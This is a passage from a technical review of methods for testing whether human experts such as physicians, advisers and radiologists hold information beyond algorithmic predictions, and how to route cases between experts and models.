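| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | <0.001 | none |
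| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | <0.001 | 265 |

The first row can be worked out by hand. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients had different outcomes and received different decisions, which was true of 6 of the 100 pairs. In five of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission and discharged the other, so a swap adds two errors. In the sixth, they had done the reverse, so a swap removes two errors.

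Six coins can fall in 64 equally likely ways. The altered data have fewer errors than the real data in only one of these, where the sixth pair swaps and the other five stay put. They have the same number of errors in six: once when nothing swaps, and five times when the sixth pair swaps along with exactly one of the others. Counting each tie as a half gives $1+6/2=4$, and $4/64=0.0625$, close to the simulated 0.061. (A conventional exact test counts ties in full, which would give $7/64$, or 0.109, so this row is weak evidence.)

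The results in the larger rows don't depend on how one treats ties. With 1,000 exact pairs, the physicians got 42 of the 44 informative pairs right. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about once in 18 billion attempts. The table gives only "<0.001" because a simulation with 1,000 altered datasets can't produce a p-value below 1/1001.

The result also doesn't depend on how the two kinds of mistake are weighted, because each swap changes the number of needless admissions and the number of missed patients by the same amount. The physicians' general caution doesn't affect the test either, because the altered datasets contain exactly as many admissions as the real one.

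### What a rejection leaves open

"Private" information in this study means anything outside the nine inputs to the score, even if it is in the patient's record. Physicians may have used the patient's age, an earlier visit or a medication list, all of which a hospital may store and a larger model could read. They may also have used the exact haemoglobin value, which the score reduces to a few levels. Alur and colleagues checked whether this lost precision explained the result by matching patients on the original measurements. No two patients were identical any more, but up to 1,000 pairs were very close matches, and the result held, with 36 swaps raising the loss and 6 lowering it. The physicians therefore used information that the nine inputs don't contain, even in exact form. A hospital deciding whether to keep physicians involved or to collect more data needs to run the test against everything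 it could feasibly give a model. "Finding the cases where human judgment adds information" discusses a later reanalysis of bleeding patients.

A tiny p-value can occur even when the gain is small. In the row with 1,000 pairs, random swapping would add 40 errors on average among 2,000 patients. So if the physicians' decisions had depended on the nine inputs alone, at the same admission rates, their accuracy on these patients would have been about two percentage points lower. That figure measures how much private information improved the physicians' own decisions, and is little guide to how much a model would gain from receiving those decisions. The section "Measuring what the expert's information is worth" discusses the model's gain.

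Nor does a rejection tell a router whom to send. Recall the invented patients with clear records, for whom the physicians are right 85% of the time and the model 90%. If the physicians' decisions are unrelated to the outcome whenever the examination isn't telling, 1,000 pairs of such patients would yield about 29 swaps that raise the loss and 11 that lower it. The test would reject comfortably, even though deferring these cases would lower accuracy. (A hospital that considers a missed patient much worse than a needless admission could still use the information, since about 21% of the patients whom the physicians admit need it, against 9% of those they discharge.)

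Some features of the bleeding study push towards rejection for reasons unrelated to expertise. Only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure during that stay, so a physician's decision to admit can help to produce the outcome that justifies it. And the researchers could see readmissions only within the same health system. A discharged patient who bled again and went elsewhere therefore counts as a correct discharge. Alur and colleagues note that a specialist, rather than the emergency physician, usually decides on the procedure, and that readmissions reveal many of the patients whom physicians wrongly sent home. Those facts reduce the problem without removing it. They also state plainly that the test doesn't allow for decisions that affect outcomes. (Outcomes that exist only for some decisions, called selective labels, belong to "Separating what experts know from their mistakes".)

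### Many experts in one test

The bleeding study pooled the decisions of all the emergency physicians, so the rejection applies to the group and not to any one physician. A few physicians who ask good questions could produce this result while their colleagues add nothing. Experts can differ a great deal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges underperformed the algorithm when they overrode it. A system that defers to judges would therefore do better if it accounted for which judge would decide the case.

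Pooling can even create dependence between decisions and outcomes when no individual expert knows anything extra. Suppose two hospitals see equal numbers of patients with the same record. At the first, 60% of these patients have an adverse outcome and physicians admit 90% out of habit. At the second, the figures are 30% and 70%. Within each hospital, physicians choose whom to admit at random. In the combined data, about 47% of admitted patients have an adverse outcome, against about 38% of discharged ones, and with enough pairs the test would reject independence. The only private information is which hospital the patient visited, which anyone could add to $X$. The bleeding study matched pairs on clinical inputs but not on hospital or physician. Matching within each hospital, or running the test separately for each physician, would rule this out but leave fewer and less closely matched pairs.

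### When the test does not reject

A failure to reject is poor evidence that an expert can be replaced. Alur and colleagues simulated pairs of cases with uninformative records, where one case in each pair was positive and the other negative. With 150 pairs, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right in 60% of them. With 25 pairs, the expert had to be right in about 75% of them for the same chance of detection.

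Real pairs are much less informative than these. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs of bleeding patients could affect the result, because physicians admitted nearly everyone. At that rate, a hospital would need about 3,400 exact pairs to obtain 150 useful ones. Rare outcomes and nearly uniform decisions both reduce the share of useful pairs, and both are common in medicine.

The test can also miss information because it detects only information that lowers the loss. If physicians consistently misread a sign and so admit the wrong patient in most pairs, swapping their decisions improves their record and $\tau$ is close to 1. The test does not reject, even though the decisions are informative because the system could reverse them.

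When there are many features, good pairs are hard to find. Alur and colleagues suggest other tests of conditional independence for this case, including kernel-based tests, which compare cases by a measure of similarity instead of pairing them. They also describe a more familiar check, which is to train one model on $X$ and another on $X$ and $M$ and see which predicts better on new cases. This gives a rough idea of the gain, but not a p-value that is as easy to interpret. Shah and Peters proved in 2018 that testing conditional independence is impossible without some assumptions about the data, so all of these methods have limits.

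It is easier to match patients on a model's prediction than on all its inputs. When Alur and colleagues matched bleeding patients on the score, only 5 of the 1,808 pairs failed to match exactly, and 71 swaps raised the loss while 5 lowered it. But this test is weaker, because two patients can get the same score from different inputs, and a physician who only weighs the nine inputs better than the formula does would pass. A rejection therefore shows that the physician adds something to this model, but a better model using the same inputs might add it too.

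The expert may also have private information about only certain kinds of cases, and testing all cases together can dilute the evidence of it. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) looks for subsets of cases where human judgment adds information. These subsets are the subject of the next section.

### Experts who act instead of predicting

Many experts also try to change the outcomes they forecast. A college adviser who learns that a student is struggling tries to prevent the failure, and if the student then succeeds, the adviser's worry looks mistaken. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapts ExpertTest to this situation with data from Georgia State University. In a randomised trial there, 520 students received intensive advising supported by algorithmic alerts, and 517 received the usual advising. The programme raised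 the six-year graduation rate by 7%. But the trial measured the effect of the whole programme, so it can't separate the effect of what advisers learned in conversation from the effects of the alerts or of having more meetings.

Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it improves the student's outcome, the adviser chose it because of information outside $X$, and it would be less helpful to students to whom that information does not apply. One adviser, for example, learned that a student's health condition made long walks difficult and planned a timetable with classrooms close together.

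They then prove that records of features, actions and outcomes can't establish expert targeting. In a version of their proof, suppose the records cover 80 students: 50 got advice and succeeded, 10 got advice and failed, and 20 got no advice and failed. In one possible world, 40 students have a hidden need that the advisers recognise. All 40 get advice and succeed. The advisers also advise 20 of the other 40 students, and half of those 20 succeed. In another world, there is no hidden need, the advisers pick 60 students at random, and the advice works for 50 of them. Both worlds produce the same records, but the advisers use private information only in the first.

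Dependence between action and outcome, given $X$, is therefore necessary but not sufficient for expert targeting, and it is necessary only if separate causal effects don't cancel exactly. Dependence means that the action changes some students' outcomes, that information outside $X$ influences the action, or both, so an adviser who gives useful advice at random can pass the test.

The adapted test swaps interventions, rather than predictions, between similar students. It also looks for dependence in both directions, because advisers who help students in trouble will often help students who go on to get low grades. After removing students with missing data, Schechtman and colleagues had 424 students and 3,507 meetings, in which advisers had ticked interventions from a list of 20. They matched students within each semester on characteristics recorded at enrolment, such as high-school grades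 and test scores, but not race or ethnicity. They used 800 pairs for grades and 700 for enrolment in the next term. After correcting for testing 20 interventions in two directions, they found that five passed.

| Intervention | Times logged | Outcome it went with | Swaps for the association | Swaps against it | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a degree plan | 1,810 | Grade average of 3.5 or more | 70 | 41 | 0.040 |
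| Schedule an appointment | 1,035 | Grade average below 3.5 | 76 | 45 | 0.040 |
| Warn about progress to degree | 666 | Grade average below 3.5 | 63 | 35 | 0.050 |
| Correct the course schedule | 503 | Grade average below 3.5 | 55 | 32 | 0.050 |
| Recommend a schedule | 1,601 | Enrolment next term | 24 | 8 | 0.040 |

These results are much less secure than those for the bleeding patients, because the matches were only approximate and the p-values are all close to 0.05. The result for recommended schedules is especially fragile. Calculating its p-value by hand from the swap counts, as for the bleeding patients, gives about 0.0023 before correction and 0.09 after. When the researchers left out students assigned to an adviser with incomplete logs, its corrected p-value rose to 0.16. None of the interventions in the first year passed the test when the outcome was persistence or graduation after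 four years.

Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two-thirds of all interventions were potentially expertly targeted, because these five types make up 5,615 of the 8,385 logged. This estimate is best read as an upper bound for these five types. It counts every intervention of a type once the type as a whole has passed the test, but a 70-to-41 split among matched students does not show that each of 1,810 degree plans was expertly targeted.

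The test treats any information outside $X$ as private, even if the university recorded it. $X$ held only facts from enrolment, plus the current semester. The researchers left out each term's grades and credits, which the university also recorded, because the test isn't designed for data that accumulate over time. An adviser could therefore pass just by looking up last term's grades.

The advisers' notes are the most persuasive part of the study. The researchers read 1,594 comments and looked for the reasons advisers gave for the interventions that passed. Some reasons were things no database would contain, such as a student being at college mainly to please a parent, or a student's family having lost their home. The advice to schedule an appointment gave the most robust result, passing at every grade threshold tested. Of the 166 reasons advisers gave for it, 109 concerned low engagement,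 usually a student who had missed an appointment or never made one. That information is outside $X$ and plainly relevant to grades, but an appointment system could record it.

The notes also suggest a different explanation for the link between recommended schedules and enrolment. Students who intend to return next term often ask for help with their timetable, so the recommendation is correlated with enrolment even if it doesn't help them. Schechtman and colleagues call this nuisance confounding. A student's request would be useful private information for a system that only predicts who will return, but it can mislead a university deciding whether its advisers' choices help students.

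This test also has the pooling problem because it combined the work of five advisers. In a later summary, Schechtman and colleagues report that advising styles differed, and that one style, which drew out more about students' lives, was associated with higher graduation rates. They propose randomly assigning advisers to students in future trials, which would help separate the advisers' contribution from the algorithm's.

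## Finding the cases where human judgment adds information

ExpertTest can show that physicians know something beyond the record, but routing also requires identifying the patients for whom this is true. One could group patients with identical records and check in which groups the physicians' decisions correlate with the outcomes. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, tried this on 2,893 of the bleeding patients from the earlier study. The nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score split them into 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients. Testing 669 groups at the 5% level can produce about 33 positive results by chance, and a correction strict enough to prevent that would make real effects very hard to detect in such small groups.

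They also grouped the patients by score alone. These groups are much larger, and the physicians' decisions tracked the outcomes at most scores, including those just above and below the admission threshold. But like matching pairs on the score, this leaves open whether a better model with the same nine inputs could add as much as the physicians did. A more useful grouping would be coarser than grouping by identical records, but fine enough that no model the hospital might realistically use could split the groups further.

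### Groups that no model can split

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, by Alur and colleagues, starts from a class of models $\mathcal F$, which could be a handful of existing products or every decision tree up to a certain size. It defines a set of cases $S$ as an indistinguishable subset if no model in $\mathcal F$ can predict who within $S$ has which outcome. The patients in $S$ may have quite different records, as long as no model in $\mathcal F$ can use those differences to predict better.

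The formal definition uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. $S$ is $\alpha$-indistinguishable if

$$\big|\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),Y\mid X\in S)\big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } f\in\mathcal F.$$

For a model that answers 0 or 1, the covariance within $S$ equals

$$P(f(X)=1)\,\big(P(Y=1\mid f(X)=1)-P(Y=1)\big).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.01. If a model flags half the patients in $S$, their average risk can be at most two percentage points above the average for $S$. But a model that flags only 1% of them could be right about every one and still meet the condition. So the tolerance can hide small groups whose outcomes a model predicts well, which is a drawback if the important cases are as rare as Meehl's broken leg.

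A multicalibrated partition divides all cases into indistinguishable subsets. The idea comes from fairness research. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues required a model's probabilities to be correct on average within every group in a large family, so that a model can't do well overall while doing badly for a minority. In *Omnipredictors* (2021), Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues restated this in terms of partitions and covariances, and proved that the average outcomes in the subsets can be used in place of the models in $\mathcal F$ under a wide range of loss functions. A hospital can therefore build the partition before it decides how much worse a missed patient is than a needless admission.

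An expert whose decisions track the outcomes within an indistinguishable subset has something that $\mathcal F$ lacks, but it need not be private information. The covariance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}_S(M,Y)=\mathbb E_S\big[\operatorname{Cov}(M,Y\mid X)\big]+\operatorname{Cov}_S\big(\mathbb E[M\mid X],\,\mathbb E[Y\mid X]\big).$$

The term $\mathbb E_S[\operatorname{Cov}(M,Y\mid X)]$ compares patients with identical records, so it can differ from zero only if the expert has private information. The other term compares patients with different records. It is positive if the expert tends to admit patients whose records imply more risk, in a way that no model in $\mathcal F$ captures. So if $\mathcal F$ is a weak class of models, an expert can look informative just by reading the record well.

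Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression*, worked out how rich $\mathcal F$ must be to rule this out. On any set of cases where the best possible prediction from $X$ beats a constant guess, some model in $\mathcal F$ must also beat the constant guess, if only slightly. If that holds, a multicalibrated partition leaves nothing more to learn from $X$, and any remaining covariance between $M$ and $Y$ comes from private information. Nobody can check this condition on every possible set of real patients, so a hospital that wants to know whether a better model could replace its physicians still has to compare patients with identical or nearly identical records.

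### Learning the partition

If $\mathcal F$ consists of a few existing models, the operator can find indistinguishable subsets without training anything, by running every model on every case and clustering the cases that get similar lists of predictions. A model that gives nearly the same prediction for every case in a subset can't distinguish them. If each model's predictions differ by at most $4\alpha$ within the subset, the subset is $\alpha$-indistinguishable, because the predictions have a standard deviation of at most $2\alpha$, an outcome between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most $1/2$, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. With eight yes-or-no models there are 256 possible lists, and cases with exactly the same list form a subset with $\alpha=0$.

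This doesn't work for a class with infinitely many models, such as all decision trees of a given depth. For these, Alur and colleagues use LSBoost, an algorithm by Globus-Harris and colleagues:

1. Start with any predictor $h$ and round its predictions to a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. For each value on the grid, collect the cases that receive that prediction and find the model in $\mathcal F$ that fits their outcomes with the lowest squared error.
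3. Replace each group's shared prediction with the new model's predictions, and round again. Some cases that were together will separate, and others will join them.
4. Repeat until a round lowers the overall mean squared error by less than a fixed amount. Keep the predictor from before that round.

Cases with the same final prediction form one subset. The mean squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so if every round must lower it by at least 0.005, the process ends after at most 200 rounds.

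To see why stopping implies indistinguishability, take a group with the shared prediction $v$ and a model $f$ with values between 0 and 1. Let $a=\mathbb E[f(X)(Y-v)]$ within the group. Changing the prediction from $v$ to $v+\eta f(X)$, with $\eta=a/\mathbb E[f(X)^2]$, lowers the group's mean squared error by $a^2/\mathbb E[f(X)^2]$, which is at least $a^2$. If $\mathcal F$ allows this rescaling and shifting, the search in step 2 would find the improvement. So once no model can lower the error in any group by $\alpha^2$, $a$ is smaller than $\alpha$ for every $f$. The covariance is then at most $2\alpha$, with the factor of two included because $v$ may differ slightly from the group's average.

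All this applies to the data given to the algorithm. If there are too few cases, or the class is too rich, the groups may not be indistinguishable among new cases. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be able to verify the condition in practice. They use the partition to decide where to look and then measure the experts' contribution directly. The partition also isn't unique, and their theory gives no rule for choosing one.

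### Using the expert's answer within each subset

Given a partition $S_1,\dots,S_K$, the method is short:

1. Within each subset, fit a linear regression of past outcomes on the expert's past decisions, $g_k(M)=a_k+b_kM$. The slope is $b_k=\operatorname{Cov}_k(M,Y)/\operatorname{Var}_k(M)$, where the subscript $k$ means "within $S_k$".
2. For a new case, use $X$ to find its subset.
3. If the slope there is zero, predict the subset's average outcome and don't ask the expert.
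4. Otherwise, ask the expert and predict $g_k(M)$.

For a decision to admit or discharge, the regression amounts to the rate of adverse outcomes among admitted patients in the subset and the rate among discharged ones. The system predicts from these rates instead of copying the physician's decision. If physicians in a subset admit far too many people, the predicted risk after "admit" is low. If the patients they discharge have adverse outcomes more often than the patients they admit, the slope is negative and the system predicts a higher risk after "discharge" than after "admit".

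The guarantee has a short proof. The best constant prediction in $S_k$ is the average outcome, with mean squared error $\operatorname{Var}_k(Y)$. Linear regression on $M$ lowers this error by $\operatorname{Cov}_k(M,Y)^2/\operatorname{Var}_k(M)$. Since $M$ lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most $1/4$, so the reduction is at least $4\operatorname{Cov}_k(M,Y)^2$. For example, a covariance of 0.1 lowers the error by at least 0.04.

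It remains to compare the constant prediction with the models. For any $f\in\mathcal F$,

$$\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]=\operatorname{Var}_k(Y)-2\operatorname{Cov}_k(f(X),Y)+\operatorname{Var}_k(f(X))+\big(\mathbb E_k[Y]-\mathbb E_k[f(X)]\big)^2,$$

which is at least $\operatorname{Var}_k(Y)-2\alpha$, because the covariance is at most $\alpha$ and the last two terms can't be negative. Together these give the theorem of Alur and colleagues:

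$$\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-g_k(M))^2\big]+4\operatorname{Cov}_k(M,Y)^2\;\le\;\mathbb E_k\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]+2\alpha.$$

Within each subset, the best linear function of the expert's answers predicts better than every model in $\mathcal F$ if $4\operatorname{Cov}_k(M,Y)^2$ exceeds $2\alpha$. A covariance of 0.1 guarantees an improvement only if $\alpha$ is below 0.02. The same holds for free text from the expert, such as clinical notes, if a model turns the text into a prediction that no linear adjustment would improve.

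Alur and colleagues prove that if $\mathcal F$ contains yes-or-no models and one of them accounts for everything the expert's decisions reveal about the outcome in a subset, then the covariance there is at most $\sqrt{\alpha/2}$, which is again 0.1 for $\alpha=0.02$. The same threshold therefore works as a test, because a larger covariance means that no model in the class can fully account for the information in the expert's decisions.

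The ambiguous and clear records in the invented hospital from earlier can serve as the two subsets. If physicians are equally good at recognising patients who need admission and patients who don't among the ambiguous records, the covariance between their decisions and the outcomes is 0.15, and asking them lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.16. Among the clear records, the covariance is 0.009, and the error falls from 0.090 to 0.089. A rule that defers whenever the covariance isn't zero would send all the clear records to the physicians, even though their answer never changes the best decision there if all errors are equally bad.

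In practice the operator therefore needs a stricter rule than "not zero". An estimated slope is almost never exactly zero anyway, because of chance variation in the data. The operator should ask the expert only where the improvement holds up on new cases and is worth more than the expert's time. ("Measuring what the expert's information is worth" covers measures based on payoffs.)

Fitting the regression separately in each subset also avoids counting the same evidence twice. A common shortcut treats the expert's answer as independent evidence and multiplies it into the model's probability. Suppose the model gives 80%, and an expert who is right 80% of the time says yes. The shortcut gives 94%. That is correct if the expert's errors are unrelated to the model's, but if the expert based the answer on the same features, the right figure may still be 80%. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026),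 in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, tested this shortcut on images that 145 people had classified. The people and the model saw the same images, and the best-calibrated model never produced the best combination. They then simulated a person who diagnoses skin lesions from the patient's age, sex and the lesion's location, while the model sees only the image. In this simulation, the best-calibrated model did produce the best combination. So private information makes the two judgments easier to combine, although it also makes choosing between them harder.

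### Chest X-rays

Alur and colleagues first applied the partition to atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. They took eight models from the leaderboard of a public competition, whose training set contained 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. Eight radiologists had read a separate set of 500 X-rays. Alur and colleagues treated the majority vote of five of them as the correct diagnosis and compared the other three with the models. Over all 500 X-rays, these three did about as well as the models.

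The researchers then clustered the images by the eight models' answers. All eight models classified one subset of 148 images, nearly 30% of the total, as positive. They therefore identified none of the true negatives in that subset, while the three radiologists identified 42.9%, 47.6% and 19.0%. The radiologists also wrongly cleared some patients, identifying only 84.0%, 72.6% and 93.4% of the true positives.

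Alur and colleagues compare radiologists and models by the correlation between their answers and the truth, and all three radiologists beat all eight models in this subset. But someone who always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, even if that answer is usually right. Routing requires knowing how many images each decider gets right. The counts below are inferred from the published rates, which fit a subset with 106 positives and 42 negatives.

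| Who decides | Positives found (of 106) | Negatives found (of 42) | Accuracy | Deferring pays if a false positive costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models (always "positive") | 106 | 0 | 71.6% | – |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 72.3% | 0.94 misses |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 65.5% | 1.45 misses |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 72.3% | 0.88 misses |

If all errors count equally, sending the whole subset to radiologist 1 or 3 gets only one more of the 148 images right, and sending it to radiologist 2 gets nine fewer right. Even a tiny fee for consulting them would rule out all three. This happens even though their answers clearly contain information, with correlations of about 0.28, 0.19 and 0.19, because nearly three-quarters of these patients have the condition. When radiologist 1 says "negative", the patient still has it about half the time, so overruling the models gains almost nothing.

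This can change with the relative harm of the two errors. If a false positive is twice as bad as a missed case, deferring to any of the three radiologists is better than using the models' answers, and deferring to radiologist 1 avoids the equivalent of 19 missed cases over the 148 images, before counting the fee. If a missed case is twice as bad as a false positive, the hospital should keep the models' answer for every image.

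The regression would use the same answers more cautiously. For radiologist 2, it predicts a risk of 78% after "positive" and 59% after "negative". A system limited to yes-or-no output would still return "positive" both times, which avoids the nine extra errors. But a hospital with only a few follow-up scans available could use the difference to decide which patients to scan first.

The partition also may not pick out the best images to refer. It groups images by what the models can predict about $Y$, but a router needs to predict where the radiologist will be right. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a router is optimal exactly when its groups are fine enough to separate the cases where the expert is the better choice from the rest. Radiologist 1 might be much better than the models on some of the 148 images and worse on others, with visible differences between the two sets. A router trained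 on that radiologist's past answers could learn to tell these images apart, but the eight models' unanimous "positive" does not distinguish them.

These radiologists saw only the X-ray, so their advantage over the eight models came from skill, not private information, and a better image model might close the gap. Even a model from the competition might do better if its probability were available instead of only a yes or no, since its confidence may have been much lower on some of these images than on others. The correct labels were also decided by a vote among other radiologists, so part of the advantage could come from reading X-rays the way those radiologists do.

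The guarantee implies little about the other 352 images, because any model that answered "positive" for some of them and "negative" for others may still be able to tell them apart. For two of four further conditions (fluid around the lung and consolidation), at least two of the three radiologists also outperformed the models on a sizeable minority of patients. The results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar, but there were too few data to be confident.

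### Escape-room photographs

In their other experiment, Alur and colleagues showed volunteers photographs of groups that had just attempted an escape room and asked them to guess whether each group had escaped. Some volunteers had no training, while others first saw four, eight or twelve examples with the answers. Instead of the photograph, the models received 33 features, such as the number of people, their ages, whether they were smiling and the type of room. The volunteers' private information was therefore everything visible in the photograph that the 33 features leave out.

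For 189 of the 860 photographs, five standard models agreed that the group had succeeded. The volunteers' guesses added considerable information about these photographs and did about as well as the models on the rest. As with the X-rays, people recognised some of the negatives that every model had called positive.

To test whether a richer class than the five models would make the volunteers unnecessary, the researchers ran LSBoost over all regression trees of depth five or less. The resulting predictor was correct on 72.2% of new photographs, compared with 67.3% for the best group of volunteers. It sorted the photographs into three subsets, and within each subset, the guesses of all four groups of volunteers were still correlated with the truth.

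The volunteers' guesses add information to this model's predictions. Alur and colleagues also conclude that no shallow tree can extract that information from the features, but this is less certain. The three subsets had predicted chances of success of 0, up to 0.1, and at least 0.9. A calibrated model with predictions that extreme would be right at least 90% of the time, but this one was right only 72.2% of the time, evidently because it had fitted its training photographs too closely. Since it was so badly calibrated on new photographs, one can't assume that its subsets were indistinguishable there, and another shallow tree might have found some of the same information.

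### The emergency room again

Alur and colleagues applied the same method to the bleeding patients. They ran LSBoost on the 2,893 patients, using trees of depth three or less that could use the nine inputs and the score, and kept 724 for testing. The method grouped the more than 5,000 possible combinations of inputs into seven subsets. Among the test patients, physicians' decisions still correlated with the outcomes within these subsets, most clearly in the fourth.

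They then fitted the regression in each subset. Predicting the subset's average outcome gave a mean squared error of 0.1442 on the test patients (95% confidence interval 0.128 to 0.161). Adding the physicians' decisions lowered it to 0.1362 (0.121 to 0.154), a difference that was not statistically significant. Both predictors were tested on the same patients, so comparing their errors patient by patient might have been more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals, but any gain was small.

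This doesn't contradict the result of ExpertTest, which can be statistically significant even when the gain is small. The physicians also admitted most patients, including everyone in the highest-risk subset, so their decisions in that subset can't distinguish one patient from another, even if they may have noticed differences at the bedside. Physicians might reveal much more if they also reported how worried they were.

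The researchers then considered a simpler way to use the partition, in which the hospital chooses for each subset whether to admit everyone, discharge everyone or let the physician decide. Since no tree in the class can separate the patients within a subset, there is little reason for the automated part of the policy to treat them differently. Three choices for each of seven subsets give $3^7=2{,}187$ possible policies. Alur and colleagues calculated how each would have performed on the test patients and discarded any policy if another was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. They describe two of the remaining policies in detail.

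| Policy | Decisions automated | Patients with an adverse outcome who are admitted | Other patients who are admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians decide everything | none | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Admit the highest-risk subset; physicians decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Physicians decide only in the fourth subset | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

Automating the highest-risk subset would change no decisions, because the physicians admitted all of those patients anyway. It would only save time and guard against an occasional oversight.

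If 42% of the test patients had an adverse outcome, as in the full data, the policy that automates 86% of decisions would miss about seven more of these patients than the physicians did and avoid about 98 needless admissions. That is an improvement only if missing a patient is less than about 14 times as bad as admitting one needlessly. Alur and colleagues caution against using the policy, because guidelines expect an automated rule to catch at least 99% of patients with an adverse outcome.

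The partition policy is also not clearly better than the score alone. Among all 3,617 patients, admitting everyone with a score above 2 catches 97% of those with an adverse outcome and admits 57% of the others, without needing a physician. The partition policy needs physicians for one patient in seven and improves on this by a few percentage points at most. Even that estimate may be too favourable, because the policy that looks best out of 2,187 tested on 724 patients will have done well partly by chance. A hospital would have to test its chosen policy on new patients.

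Physicians may also decide when to follow a prediction. Alur and colleagues account for this by building the partition around rules that physicians might use, such as ignoring the score for anyone over 65. The average outcome in each subset is then nearly as accurate as any model in $\mathcal F$ on the patients for whom the physician follows the prediction. The guarantee can be loose, though. With $\alpha=0.01$ and a physician who follows the prediction half the time, the theorem allows an extra squared error of 0.12. It also assumes that the physician's rule depends only on $X$, so it doesn't cover a physician who acts on $U$, for example by overriding the score because the patient has just mentioned a blood thinner.

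## Measuring what the expert's information is worth

A hospital may find that its physicians can distinguish patients whom the model can't, and still not know whether their answers are worth paying for. Decision theorists judge a signal by its effect on payoffs, which correlations and squared errors don't measure. The value of information is the expected payoff from the best use of the signal, minus the expected payoff from the best use of what the decision-maker already knew. Among the clear records in the invented hospital, the physicians' answers lower the squared error slightly, but if both kinds of error are equally bad, the answers never change the best decision, so their value there is zero.

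### Whether to look at the sky

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, illustrate the idea with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. Getting wet has a loss of 100, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 50, and the other two combinations of weather and choice have no loss. Suppose a weather model gives the chance of rain, and the morning sky is dark on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones.

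At a forecast of 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an average payoff of $-0.3\times100=-30$ and taking it has an average payoff of $-0.7\times50=-35$, so the best payoff from the forecast alone is −30. A dark sky raises the chance of rain to 66%, and a light one lowers it to 5%. Someone who looks up will therefore take the umbrella only if the sky is dark. They get wet on 3% of days and carry the umbrella when it doesn't rain on 14%, for an average payoff of $-3-7=-10$, so looking up is worth $-10-(-30)=20$.

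If the forecast gives a 2% chance of rain, a dark sky raises it only to 8%. Carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in three, so looking at the sky has no value because nothing seen there would change the decision.

| Forecast | Best payoff without looking | Best payoff after looking | Value of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 20% | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| 30% | −30 | −10 | 20 |
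| 50% | −25 | −10 | 15 |
| 90% | −5 | −5 | 0 |

With these numbers, following the sky gives an average loss of 10 whatever the forecast. Looking up therefore reduces the expected loss for forecasts between 10% and 80%. The reduction is largest, about 23, at a forecast of one in three, where the two actions have the same expected loss if the person doesn't look up. If looking up itself added a loss of 12, say because the person had to get up early, it would be worth doing only for forecasts between 22% and 56%.

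### When to consult the expert

For the general definition, let $s(a,Y)$ be the payoff from action $a$ when the outcome is $Y$. The best expected payoff for someone who has a signal $V$ is

$$B(V)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_a \mathbb E\big[s(a,Y)\mid V\big]\Big].$$

Guo and colleagues define the agent-complementary information value of a signal as what it adds to the best use of another agent's decisions. For an expert's decision $M$ and a model's prediction $h(X)$, this is

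$$\operatorname{ACIV}(M;h(X))=B\big(h(X),M\big)-B\big(h(X)\big).$$

If the forecast is 30% on half of all days and 2% on the others, the complementary value of the sky is the average of 20 and 0, which is 10.

The value of the expert's information on its own, $B(M)$ minus the best payoff with no signal, can be a poor measure of what it adds to the model's information. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that depends on whether two fair coins match. Seeing one coin does not help predict the outcome, but seeing both is enough to know it.

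A router has to decide before it has the expert's answer, so it needs the value at each $x$, averaged over the answers the expert might give:

$$v(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\mathbb E\big[s(a,Y)\mid X=x,M\big]\,\Big|\,X=x\Big]-\max_a\mathbb E\big[s(a,Y)\mid X=x\big].$$

Consulting the expert yields the first term minus the fee $c(x)$, and leaving the case with the model yields the second term. The system should therefore consult when $v(x)>c(x)$. In the invented hospital, $v$ is 0.30 for ambiguous records and 0 for clear ones. Its average, 0.15, equals the rise in accuracy from 0.70 to 0.85 that the best router achieved before fees. For yes-or-no decisions, this rule matches the deferral rule except where reversing the expert's answer would be best. With graded answers or more than two classes, consulting can also be worth the fee when the benefit comes only from combining the expert's answer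 with the model's.

(Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level value, which is the gain on cases where the signal turned out a particular way. At a 30% forecast, the sky is worth about 49 on dark mornings and nothing on light ones. A router can't use those figures directly, because it would have to look up first to know which applied.)

The value also depends on the payoffs. Suppose, as before, that physicians' decisions on clear records are unrelated to the outcome unless the examination is telling. Their answers then have some value if missing a patient is about 4 to 10 times as bad as admitting one needlessly. Below that range, the hospital should discharge all these patients whatever the physicians decide, and above it, the hospital should admit them all.

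A hospital that can't agree on the payoffs may still be able to rank its sources of information. By the statistician David Blackwell's definition, one signal is more informative than another if it is worth at least as much in every decision problem. For yes-or-no outcomes, Guo and colleagues need to compare signals only on problems with two actions, with one such problem for each probability at which the better action might change.

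### Estimating the value from past cases

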